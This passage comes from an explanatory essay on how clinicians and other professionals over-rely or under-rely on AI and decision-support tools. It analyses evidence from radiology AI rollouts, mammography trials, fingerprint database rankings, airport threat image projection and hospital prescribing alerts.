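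The doctors' override rate, 93%, was almost the same as the share of alerts that were wrong. By the identity above, the doctors followed about as many bad alerts as the number of good alerts they rejected. But they rejected more than half of the good alerts, which only the case-by-case review could show.

The review also showed that the hospital's log was an unreliable measure of acceptance. Park and colleagues had picked 182 of the alerts because the log counted them as followed. According to the patients' records, at least 155 of those were overrides, in which the doctor dropped the order after the alert but prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

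Expert judgment is an unreliable standard, though. The reviewers agreed moderately about the alerts (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less about the doctors' responses (0.28), then settled their differences by discussion. Doctors followed wrong advice in only 8 cases, so changing a few verdicts would change that rate substantially. Park and colleagues also drew their cases from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so these rates don't describe the whole system. And we don't know what the doctors would have prescribed in those 8 cases without an alert.

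#### Patient outcomes

Although patients' later outcomes seem like a more objective test than a reviewer's opinion, the doctor's decision affects which outcomes anyone observes. Further tests may expose a false alarm, but usually nobody checks on a patient whom the doctor has sent home.

Suppose that doctors follow the aid every time for the 1,000 patients above, and that the hospital retests everyone the aid flagged but only 4% of those it cleared. (In the pulmonary embolism rollout, 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days.) The hospital would find all 119 false alarms. If it chose the 4% at random, it would find on average fewer than one of the 18 missed cases. The aid's sensitivity would appear to be over 99%, and the doctors would appear to make commission errors but almost no omission errors.

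In reality, people with a missed illness are more likely to come back than healthy people, so the hospital would learn of more than one. But some would go elsewhere, recover on their own or die of something that nobody connects with the scan. This gap is serious because hospital records are worst at detecting missed illnesses, and the mammography experiments suggest that an aid's misses do more harm than its false alarms.

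Treatment can also hide errors. If a doctor accepts an AI's false alarm and prescribes blood thinners for a clot that isn't there, the patient may well do fine, and the record will appear to show a successfully treated clot.

#### Randomized and staggered rollouts

A hospital can randomly decide which patients' doctors see the aid, or introduce it at different sites on different dates. Comparing the groups shows whether people do better with the aid than without it, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as a way to bypass measuring overreliance. But the result combines the aid's benefits and harms. If an aid helps doctors find ten extra cancers but leads them to miss four they would otherwise have found, the trial shows only a net gain of six.

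To separate the two, the hospital could run the aid for every patient but hide its output in the control group. Researchers would then compare doctors who saw the aid's advice with doctors who didn't, in cases where the aid was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this logic to experiments that didn't record people's opinions before they saw the advice. For each case, it compares the average decisions of a group with AI and a group without it, and uses the difference to infer how often people accepted the advice.

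In a workplace, each patient is normally seen by a doctor with the AI or a doctor without it, so the comparison has to pool a very large number of different patients. Suppose 0.4% of women at a screening clinic have breast cancer and the AI misses 12% of cancers. A trial with 100,000 women would include about 48 cancers that the AI missed, or 24 in each group. If the British laboratory result carried over exactly, readers would find about 17 of the 24 without the AI and 9 of the 24 with it, a difference the trial might just detect. An effect a third as large would be indistinguishable from chance. This is a strong practical argument for laboratory studies, which can show the same difficult image to every reader.

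Another weakness of staggered rollouts is that other things change while the aid spreads. In the pulmonary embolism hospitals, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% afterward. Comparing sites that have the aid with sites that don't yet have it controls for changes that affect all sites equally, but not for changes specific to one site. Doctors may also carry habits they learned from the aid into cases where they don't see it, which would make the aid's effect look smaller.

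#### Accidental software faults

Sometimes software gives the wrong advice because of a technical fault. If the fault is unrelated to how difficult a case is, researchers can treat it as an accidental experiment and compare decisions on similar cases, some of which received correct advice and others wrong advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault at a child-welfare hotline, where software sometimes showed staff a miscalculated risk score.

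Most of the scores shown there were equal or very close to the intended ones, so the fault provides little evidence of how people respond to a glaring mistake. The intended scores were themselves only the model's estimates from correct data, so a corrupted score could by luck be more accurate. Faults can also affect some cases more than others. This one replaced some information with zeros, which makes no difference for a family whose true value is zero.

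Human error can also produce wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing such errors. For violent offenses, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A single overall rate of following wrong advice would have hidden that difference.

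### Seeded errors in live work

Researchers can plant wrong advice instead of waiting for an accident. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, did this with fingerprint examiners. When police find a print at a crime scene, a computer can search a database and return a list of candidates, ranked by similarity to the print. An examiner then compares the candidates with the print and decides whether any match.

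Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 lists per examiner and 15 candidates per list, for 55,200 comparisons in all. The researchers varied where the matching print appeared. Because they knew the right answer and controlled the order, they could attribute differences in errors to a candidate's position instead of to the print itself.

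The matching print's position in the computer-ranked list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it and how often they wrongly called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a match with the wrong person's print (a false identification) near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. They spent more time on whichever print came first, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Overlooking a match because the computer ranked it low resembles an omission error, and accepting a wrong print because it ranked high resembles a commission error. This is good evidence that both occur among professionals doing their ordinary work.

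*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that if a system puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. Some of that would be a sensible use of time rather than overreliance. An experimenter who moves matches down the list makes the system less reliable than the one examiners are used to. Laboratory researchers do the same when they add errors to an aid's advice. But fingerprint systems at the time of that warning were some way from 95%. According to a review of fingerprint evidence by AAAS (2017), an American scientific society, the best system in a 2010 US government evaluation ranked the right person first for 66.7% of crime-scene prints.

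The false identifications are harder to defend, because a high rank is a poor reason to overlook differences between prints. AAAS notes that these systems search for similar prints and are not designed to determine whether two prints came from the same finger, so a high rank is a reason to look at a candidate carefully.

False identifications are also rare, which helps explain why the study needed so many lists. *Toward better AFIS practice* cites a well-known test in which examiners made false identifications 0.1% of the time and missed true matches 7.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, 55,200 comparisons would produce about 55 false identifications.

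A laboratory experiment on a similar task found no effect on decisions. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people online to compare a criminal's face with three candidates, to which they had randomly assigned computer confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for the lowest. But they were no more likely to identify it as the criminal. The faces scored 98, 90 and 84 received 35%, 32% and 34% of the identifications. This result would have suggested that computer rankings change fingerprint examiners' impressions but not their decisions, whereas the field study did find an effect on decisions. The two studies aren't closely comparable, though, since each participant in the experiment made only one such decision and laypeople judging faces differ from examiners judging prints.

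#### Threat image projection

Airports plant test cases on a far larger scale. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats into the images of passengers' bags while security officers are working. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that officers see a message when they miss an inserted threat, detect one correctly, or raise an alarm when the system has inserted nothing. Many countries require TIP, and airports use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

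TIP measures detection rather than overreliance because the officer receives no advice about the bag. A hospital could adapt it by adding old scans with known answers to a radiologist's queue, sometimes with a wrong AI result attached. The hospital would reveal the test before anyone acted on the report, so no patient's care would depend on the answer. The radiologist would be doing ordinary work, and the hospital would know exactly how many wrong AI results it had shown.

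One difficulty, judging from experience with TIP, is that test cases may look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had officers rate a representative sample of TIP images, and about a third contained visible artifacts or unrealistic scenarios. A radiologist who recognized a planted scan would take extra care with it, so the hospital would underestimate overreliance.

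The tests may also change the behavior they measure, since they make threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on inserting extra targets with feedback and suggests that TIP might directly improve the detection of rare threats. That would benefit an airport, but a hospital that regularly planted wrong AI results would be measuring radiologists who had learned to expect them, so its figures might not apply to hospitals without such tests.

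### Selective use and missing denominators

People at work can often choose when to consult an aid, which distorts any comparison between cases with and without it. In the pulmonary embolism rollout, the median radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image for only 32% of its notifications, and in PRAIM, a study of German breast screening, radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. Suppose doctors make mistakes on 2% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, and the aid changes neither rate. If they open it only for hard cases, the records will show an error rate five times as high with the aid as without it. If they open it only for easy cases, the aid will seem to prevent most mistakes. A log may also record agreement when the doctor never looked at the advice.

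Incident reports have a different flaw. They record failures but not how often the aid was used or gave wrong advice. Suppose a hospital receives 20 reports in a year of doctors harming patients by following an aid's wrong advice. If the aid gave wrong advice 40 times that year, doctors followed it and caused harm in half of those cases, but if it gave wrong advice 4,000 times, they did so in only 0.5%. Dividing by total uses would not solve the problem, because the resulting rate could be low just because the aid is rarely wrong. The hospital needs to know how often the aid was wrong, including the times a doctor noticed the error and no harm followed.

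The count of failures is also incomplete. If a doctor misses a tumor that the AI also missed, the records may list it as an ordinary human error. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical problems like the one at the hotline are not uncommon, but that organizations are seldom open about them.

A single well-investigated incident can still prove that a certain kind of error happens. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, three FBI examiners and an independent expert wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in detention. According to AAAS, government investigators found that the examiners had begun to see features in the crime-scene print because they had seen them in Mayfield's own prints. The case shows that several experts can make the same false identification, but it can't show how often examiners correctly rejected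 a similar-looking print, because nobody opens an investigation when they do.

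## What happens when radiologists use AI on real patients?

Radiology records show signs that doctors sometimes defer to AI too much and sometimes ignore it when it is right. The clearest case of ignored advice comes from Swedish breast screening, where radiologists seem to have trusted an AI's warnings less than a colleague's.

### Five years with a clot detector

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one academic health system. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. The data include both the AI's result and the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 of the scans.

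When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious spot. But for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. The AI therefore worked more as a second opinion than as an initial suggestion, which should have limited automation bias.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate leveled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider whether radiologists learned that the alerts were usually right or got used to the AI and stopped checking it properly. They add that fear of liability may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI.

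We can test these explanations against the diagnosis rate. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. If it kept doing so while rejections fell by 18 points, radiologists should have gone from diagnosing clots on about 9% of scans to about 11%, whether the newly accepted alerts were right or wrong. But the researchers saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, which averaged 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% afterward.

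The monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a two-point rise could be hard to see. But the flat rate could also mean that the alerts changed. If the AI began to raise fewer false alarms, rejections would fall even if radiologists behaved as before. The mix of hospitals also changed, as five sites joined the original three. The yearly figures give every site equal weight, regardless of size.

Some evidence also suggests that radiologists did not come to defer to the AI in general. They kept diagnosing clots on 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared throughout, which they would not have done if they had stopped thinking for themselves. I think the numbers most likely reflect a mixture of learning, deference and better alerts, but the proportions are unknown because nobody established which of the rejected alerts were right.

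Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected positive results. In the first year, those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65%. That figure fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month once the AI was in use, which works out to about seven positive results in a full year. A radiologist who rejects 13% of positive results in the long run has a 38% chance of rejecting none of seven.

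Experience and time pressure seemed likely to matter, based on the laboratory experiments. In clinical use, radiologists more than 20 years out of medical school rejected 19.4% of positive results, compared with 16.6% for those in their first five years. Radiologists rejected 18.5% on day shifts and 15.4% at night. Both differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Women rejected fewer positive results than men (11.6% against 18.0%), a difference that was barely statistically significant.

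The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert's image, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used this to divide 153 of them into four groups. The group that looked least often, at 8% of alerts, accepted 81% of the AI's positive results. Acceptance was 91% in the group that looked at 26% of alerts and 81% in the group that looked at 45%. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the last was vetting it. That is plausible, but radiologists could also be looking because they disagree, since one who sees no clot has a reason to check what the AI marked. Accepting an alert without looking at its image is not necessarily deference either, because the radiologist already had the scan open and may have found the clot unaided.

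Repeat scans within 30 days give limited evidence of who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked. When a radiologist had rejected a positive result from the AI, neither found a clot on 65% of the repeat scans, but both found one on 31%. Some of those may be clots that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, and others may have formed later. The groups also appear to be small. The percentages are consistent with 48 and 26 patients, so the 31% is probably eight people.

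Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but their figures show deaths within 30 days rising from 4.3% of patients to 5.1%, which is more than chance would explain. The period with AI also included the Covid-19 pandemic and many more emergency patients, so the mortality figures can't show whether relying on the AI harmed patients.

Radiologists rarely report deferring to AI. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression, and only four said they looked less carefully at scans it had labeled negative. But 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. People are also bad at noticing their own automation bias. In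 the British mammography experiment, the changes in readers' eye movements were far too small for the readers to notice.

### A warning from the AI or from a colleague

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study can be used to compare advice from an AI with advice from a person. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports what happened to the 5,489 women whose cases were discussed.

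| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

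In the discussions, radiologists recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. But 22% of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, more than six times the rate among those recalled after one radiologist flagged them. This suggests underreliance on the AI. If the radiologists had required equally strong evidence in both situations, we might expect recalls to find cancer about equally often. The higher rate suggests that they acted only on the AI's most convincing warnings and would have found more cancers by acting on others.

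Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the gap remained when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of AI-only recalls and 3% of recalls prompted by one radiologist. This is evidence against the possible objection that the AI finds more early cancers that would never have caused harm.

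A more serious problem is that these figures are averages, while a difference in standards would show up in borderline cases. Suppose the discussions recalled every woman with at least a 2% chance of cancer, no matter who had flagged her. Suppose also that of the 1,886 women flagged by the AI, 86 had a 22% chance of cancer and 1,800 had a 0.5% chance, while of the 1,858 flagged by single radiologists, 263 had a 3.4% chance and 1,595 had a 0.5% chance. The discussions would then have produced exactly the recall rates and cancer rates in the table without any prejudice against the AI.

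To rule this out, we would need to know how many of the women sent home turned out to have cancer. If at least 62 of the 1,800 women flagged only by the AI did, their average risk was higher than that of the women recalled because one radiologist had flagged them. The discussions sent home 388 women flagged by the AI and one radiologist. Ten cancers among them would put their average risk above that of the women recalled because two radiologists had flagged them.

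Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may pick up subtler signs, which would give radiologists less visible evidence to consider in the discussion. This could well explain why many AI-only warnings were rejected. It explains rejections less well when the AI and one radiologist both flagged a woman, because a person had seen something suspicious on each of those mammograms. If the AI can detect cancers that radiologists can't see even when it points to them, rejecting its warnings is understandable but still underreliance.

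In a reader study from Strasbourg, radiologists were also more skeptical of AI than of one another. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the second reader saw marks from a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists', and the researchers revealed the source only half the time.

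When the first reading was wrong, second readers were more likely to correct it if it came from the AI than if it came from a human. After controlling for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Most of this difference came from the AI's false alarms, but some of those may have been easier to recognize. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, compared with 21% of those about benign masses.

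The effect of revealing the source is harder to explain in this way, because the researchers chose at random when to reveal it. Second readers corrected 13.6% of errors when they didn't know who or what had made the first reading, and 19.1% when they did. Participants in most of the laboratory studies described earlier always knew that the advice came from a computer, so this result suggests that they would have been more compliant if they hadn't known.

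Skepticism also led second readers to reject 13 correct cancer findings, all from the AI. They corrected 193 of the first reader's 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 misses (38%), which is consistent with the laboratory prediction that missed cancers are the more dangerous kind of wrong advice. Final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because this AI raised more false alarms than second readers could correct.

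### What PRAIM's logs reveal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German screening study that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

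The software tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist before anyone reads them. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious mammograms to be clear, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

Unlike most workplace software, the safety net records the radiologist's opinion before showing its advice. That opinion isn't entirely independent, because radiologists could see that the mammogram had no "normal" tag. The prompt appeared for 2,233 women whose mammograms a radiologist had judged clear, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases (48%). After further discussion with colleagues, 541 of the 1,077 women were recalled, and 204 of those recalled had cancer.

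Radiologists accepted 873 prompts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. It would be unfair to call all of these overreliance, because accepting a prompt only sends the case to a discussion, and 19% of accepted prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, a higher rate than for the average recall in the study. The discussions also stopped most of the false alarms, leaving 337 women recalled without a cancer diagnosis.

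Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because two radiologists read every mammogram and the other one might have caught some of them. We also don't know how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up, which could reveal underreliance on a larger scale than any in the Swedish data.

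If an AI tag of "normal" leads radiologists to overlook cancers, these omission errors should appear among the mammograms with that tag. The software tagged every woman's mammograms but showed the tags only to radiologists who used the AI viewer, so the control group provides a comparison. Eisemann and colleagues published the counts in this table but did not compare the cancer rates, which are calculated here from those counts.

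| Mammograms the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Had a biopsy | 0.053% | 0.080% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 women | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found cancer at 55% of the rate of those who could not, which happens to be the same proportion as in the British experiment. But there were only 45 cancers in total, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction to almost none. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

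Selection bias is a bigger problem, because some radiologists read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Comparing only normal-tagged mammograms removes much of this bias, but perhaps not all. The AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious cases, so a radiologist who noticed something odd on a normal-tagged mammogram might have switched programs before finishing. That would have moved a likely cancer into the control group, because a mammogram counted toward the AI group only if the radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer.

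The recall figures also count against the omission explanation. If radiologists had trusted the normal tag too much, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. They then found less to biopsy, as we would expect if fewer of the women in the AI group had cancer to begin with. However, they may have recalled the wrong women.

Reading times are ambiguous too. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or prompt. They may have searched less because of the tag, but normal mammograms are also quicker to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

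Even if omission errors caused the whole difference in cancers found, the loss would be small compared with the gain. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the normal-tagged mammograms instead of 20, a loss of about 16. They found 204 cancers after safety-net prompts.

### Computer-aided detection, a precedent

Before current AI tools, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. American regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

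An early reader study suggested that incorrect output from computer-aided detection (CAD) can lead readers to miss cancers. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Half of the sets showed cancer, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of those 30 cancers correctly. The readers found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark.

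This happened even though the researchers had told readers to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks. They did not assign readers to the groups at random. But the CAD group had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications probably doesn't explain its poor results.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues found a smaller effect when 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that the radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers diagnosed within a year that CAD had not marked when they read without it, and 30.1% when they read with it. For cancers that CAD had marked, the share barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%.

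Other reader studies had more encouraging results for detection. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had appeared between screenings, mixed with mammograms of healthy women. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32% to 42%, but also the share of healthy women they recalled from 17% to 24%.

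Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied American clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists' overall accuracy was lower with CAD. Yee reports in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that a later study by the same group again found more false alarms with CAD but about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it. CAD improved no measure of accuracy (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (England and Jiang, *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy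 in digital screening mammography*, 2015). Because this compares the same radiologists, the lower sensitivity can't be explained by weaker radiologists being more likely to use CAD.

The reader studies therefore correctly predicted that CAD would cause extra recalls and that radiologists using it might miss cancers they would have found alone. The lower sensitivity in Lehman and colleagues' data fits the second prediction, but confirming the mechanism would require knowing which of the missed cancers CAD had failed to mark.

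Recalls did not increase everywhere. In *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*, Ridley describes four radiologists who worked at both a practice with CAD and a hospital without it. They recalled about 11% of women at each.

Cancer detection did not increase as expected from some reader studies, and underreliance may be part of the reason. In a University of Chicago study, radiologists dismissed 70% of correct CAD marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. They may have developed this habit because so few marks point to cancer. The CAD system in the British experiment placed an average of about two marks on each case. In a screening population where five women in 1,000 have cancer, that is roughly 400 marks for every cancer.

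Fenton concluded that insurers should stop paying for CAD. According to Pillar, he also conceded that better digital images might have helped radiologists so much that any benefit from CAD became too small to detect. Modern AI is far more accurate, so CAD's failure is a poor guide to whether today's systems will help. It is better evidence about how people respond to an aid. The same radiologists can ignore many of an aid's correct marks and still be misled when it marks nothing.

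### What a good result can hide

A British trial of CAD found no overall effect on cancer detection. But when Alberdi and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found benefits and harms that depended on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. The same mix of benefits and harms can occur even when the overall result is clearly positive.

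The best evidence that modern AI improves screening comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group, while two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the final results, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, without more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026).

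Randomization prevented radiologists from steering easy cases toward the AI, as some did in PRAIM. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Many cancers that radiologists miss because of an AI should eventually show up as interval cancers. These were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large net increase in missed cancers unlikely.

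But overreliance could still have delayed some women's diagnoses. Suppose that 0.8% of the women had cancer, or about 424 in each group, and that the AI missed 12% of those cancers, or 51. If the British laboratory result applied fully to MASAI, radiologists in the AI group would overlook about 16 cancers that they would have found without the AI. MASAI's improvement in sensitivity corresponds to about 28 more cancers detected. The AI could have helped radiologists find 28 extra cancers and caused them to miss none, or helped them find 44 and caused them to miss 16.

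## Why do clinicians override most computer alerts?

Prescribing software can alert a doctor who orders a drug that could harm the patient, for example because the patient is allergic to it. Doctors in hospitals reject most alerts, including many correct ones, whereas medical students in a laboratory experiment followed most of the false alerts they saw.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran the experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to order medicines for nine hypothetical patients. Each case listed three or eight medicines, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In three others, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining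 three, the software checked nothing, and the students knew this.

| Share of cases | No checking | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong decision support therefore increased both omission errors (the first row) and commission errors (the second). This happened even though the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Correct alerts prevented most of the mistakes that students made without help.

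Hospital records show a different pattern from laboratory findings of overreliance. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found override rates ranging from about half of alerts to 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Even if all 1,074 accepted alerts were false, prescribers would have wrongly followed only about 1% of the alerts they saw.

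In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, doctors followed only about 2% of the wrong alerts, while the students in the experiment followed false alerts in 64% of cases. The Seoul sample favored alerts that doctors often overrode, so 2% may be too low, but the true rate would have to be about 30 times higher to match the experiment.

### What the log counts as an override

Most of these alerts come from fixed rules. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the software shows an alert and records both the alert and what the doctor does next.

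In Birmingham, an allergy alert pauses the order until the doctor either accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. The alert rules are broad, and only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug named in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine.

The Seoul system shows its warning as text beside the order and requires no response. Researchers there count an override whenever the doctor leaves the order unchanged, even if the doctor never noticed the warning. In an earlier study using the system's logs alone, Park and colleagues calculated an override rate of only 61.9%, partly because they looked at different alerts and partly because they missed the re-entered orders described earlier.

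An override can also be a decision to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them, but in 650 of the 742 overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Some may never have done so, but it would still be misleading to say that all of these doctors rejected the advice.

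Clinicians override some alerts because the software is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that reminds hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. The alert appears if a doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it, when the doctor can do nothing useful in response.

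### Judging whether an override was appropriate

Reviewers usually write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own clinical experience. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patient's record and decide whether the override met the criteria. For example, they may approve an override of an allergy alert if the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction.

Reviewers in the studies collected by Poly and colleagues agreed much more closely than the Seoul reviewers did, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but their criteria could still have been wrong. Across the studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts and from 27% to 87.5% for kidney alerts. Doctors at different hospitals are unlikely to differ that much in skill. The alerts differed, and some reviewers were probably stricter than others.

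The reason a doctor gives for overriding an alert is weak evidence of why they overrode it. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons, and reviewers often accept it if the patient's record supports it. In Birmingham, doctors most often chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8% of overrides). But physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default, because they saw so many false alerts.

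Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm. Five of the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk compared with appropriate overrides. This shows that reviewers can identify the dangerous cases, but it doesn't measure how many injuries doctors would have prevented by following the alerts, since some patients would have been injured by the alternative drug or by going without treatment.

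Wrongly accepted alerts can also cause harm, but hospitals are less likely to notice it. The students in the experiment left out a safe and necessary medicine, an error that a hospital log would record as a successful alert.

### Are most alerts simply wrong?

The simplest explanation for high override rates is that alerts have a low positive predictive value. This accounts for nearly all the overrides in Seoul. In Birmingham, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and in 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts.

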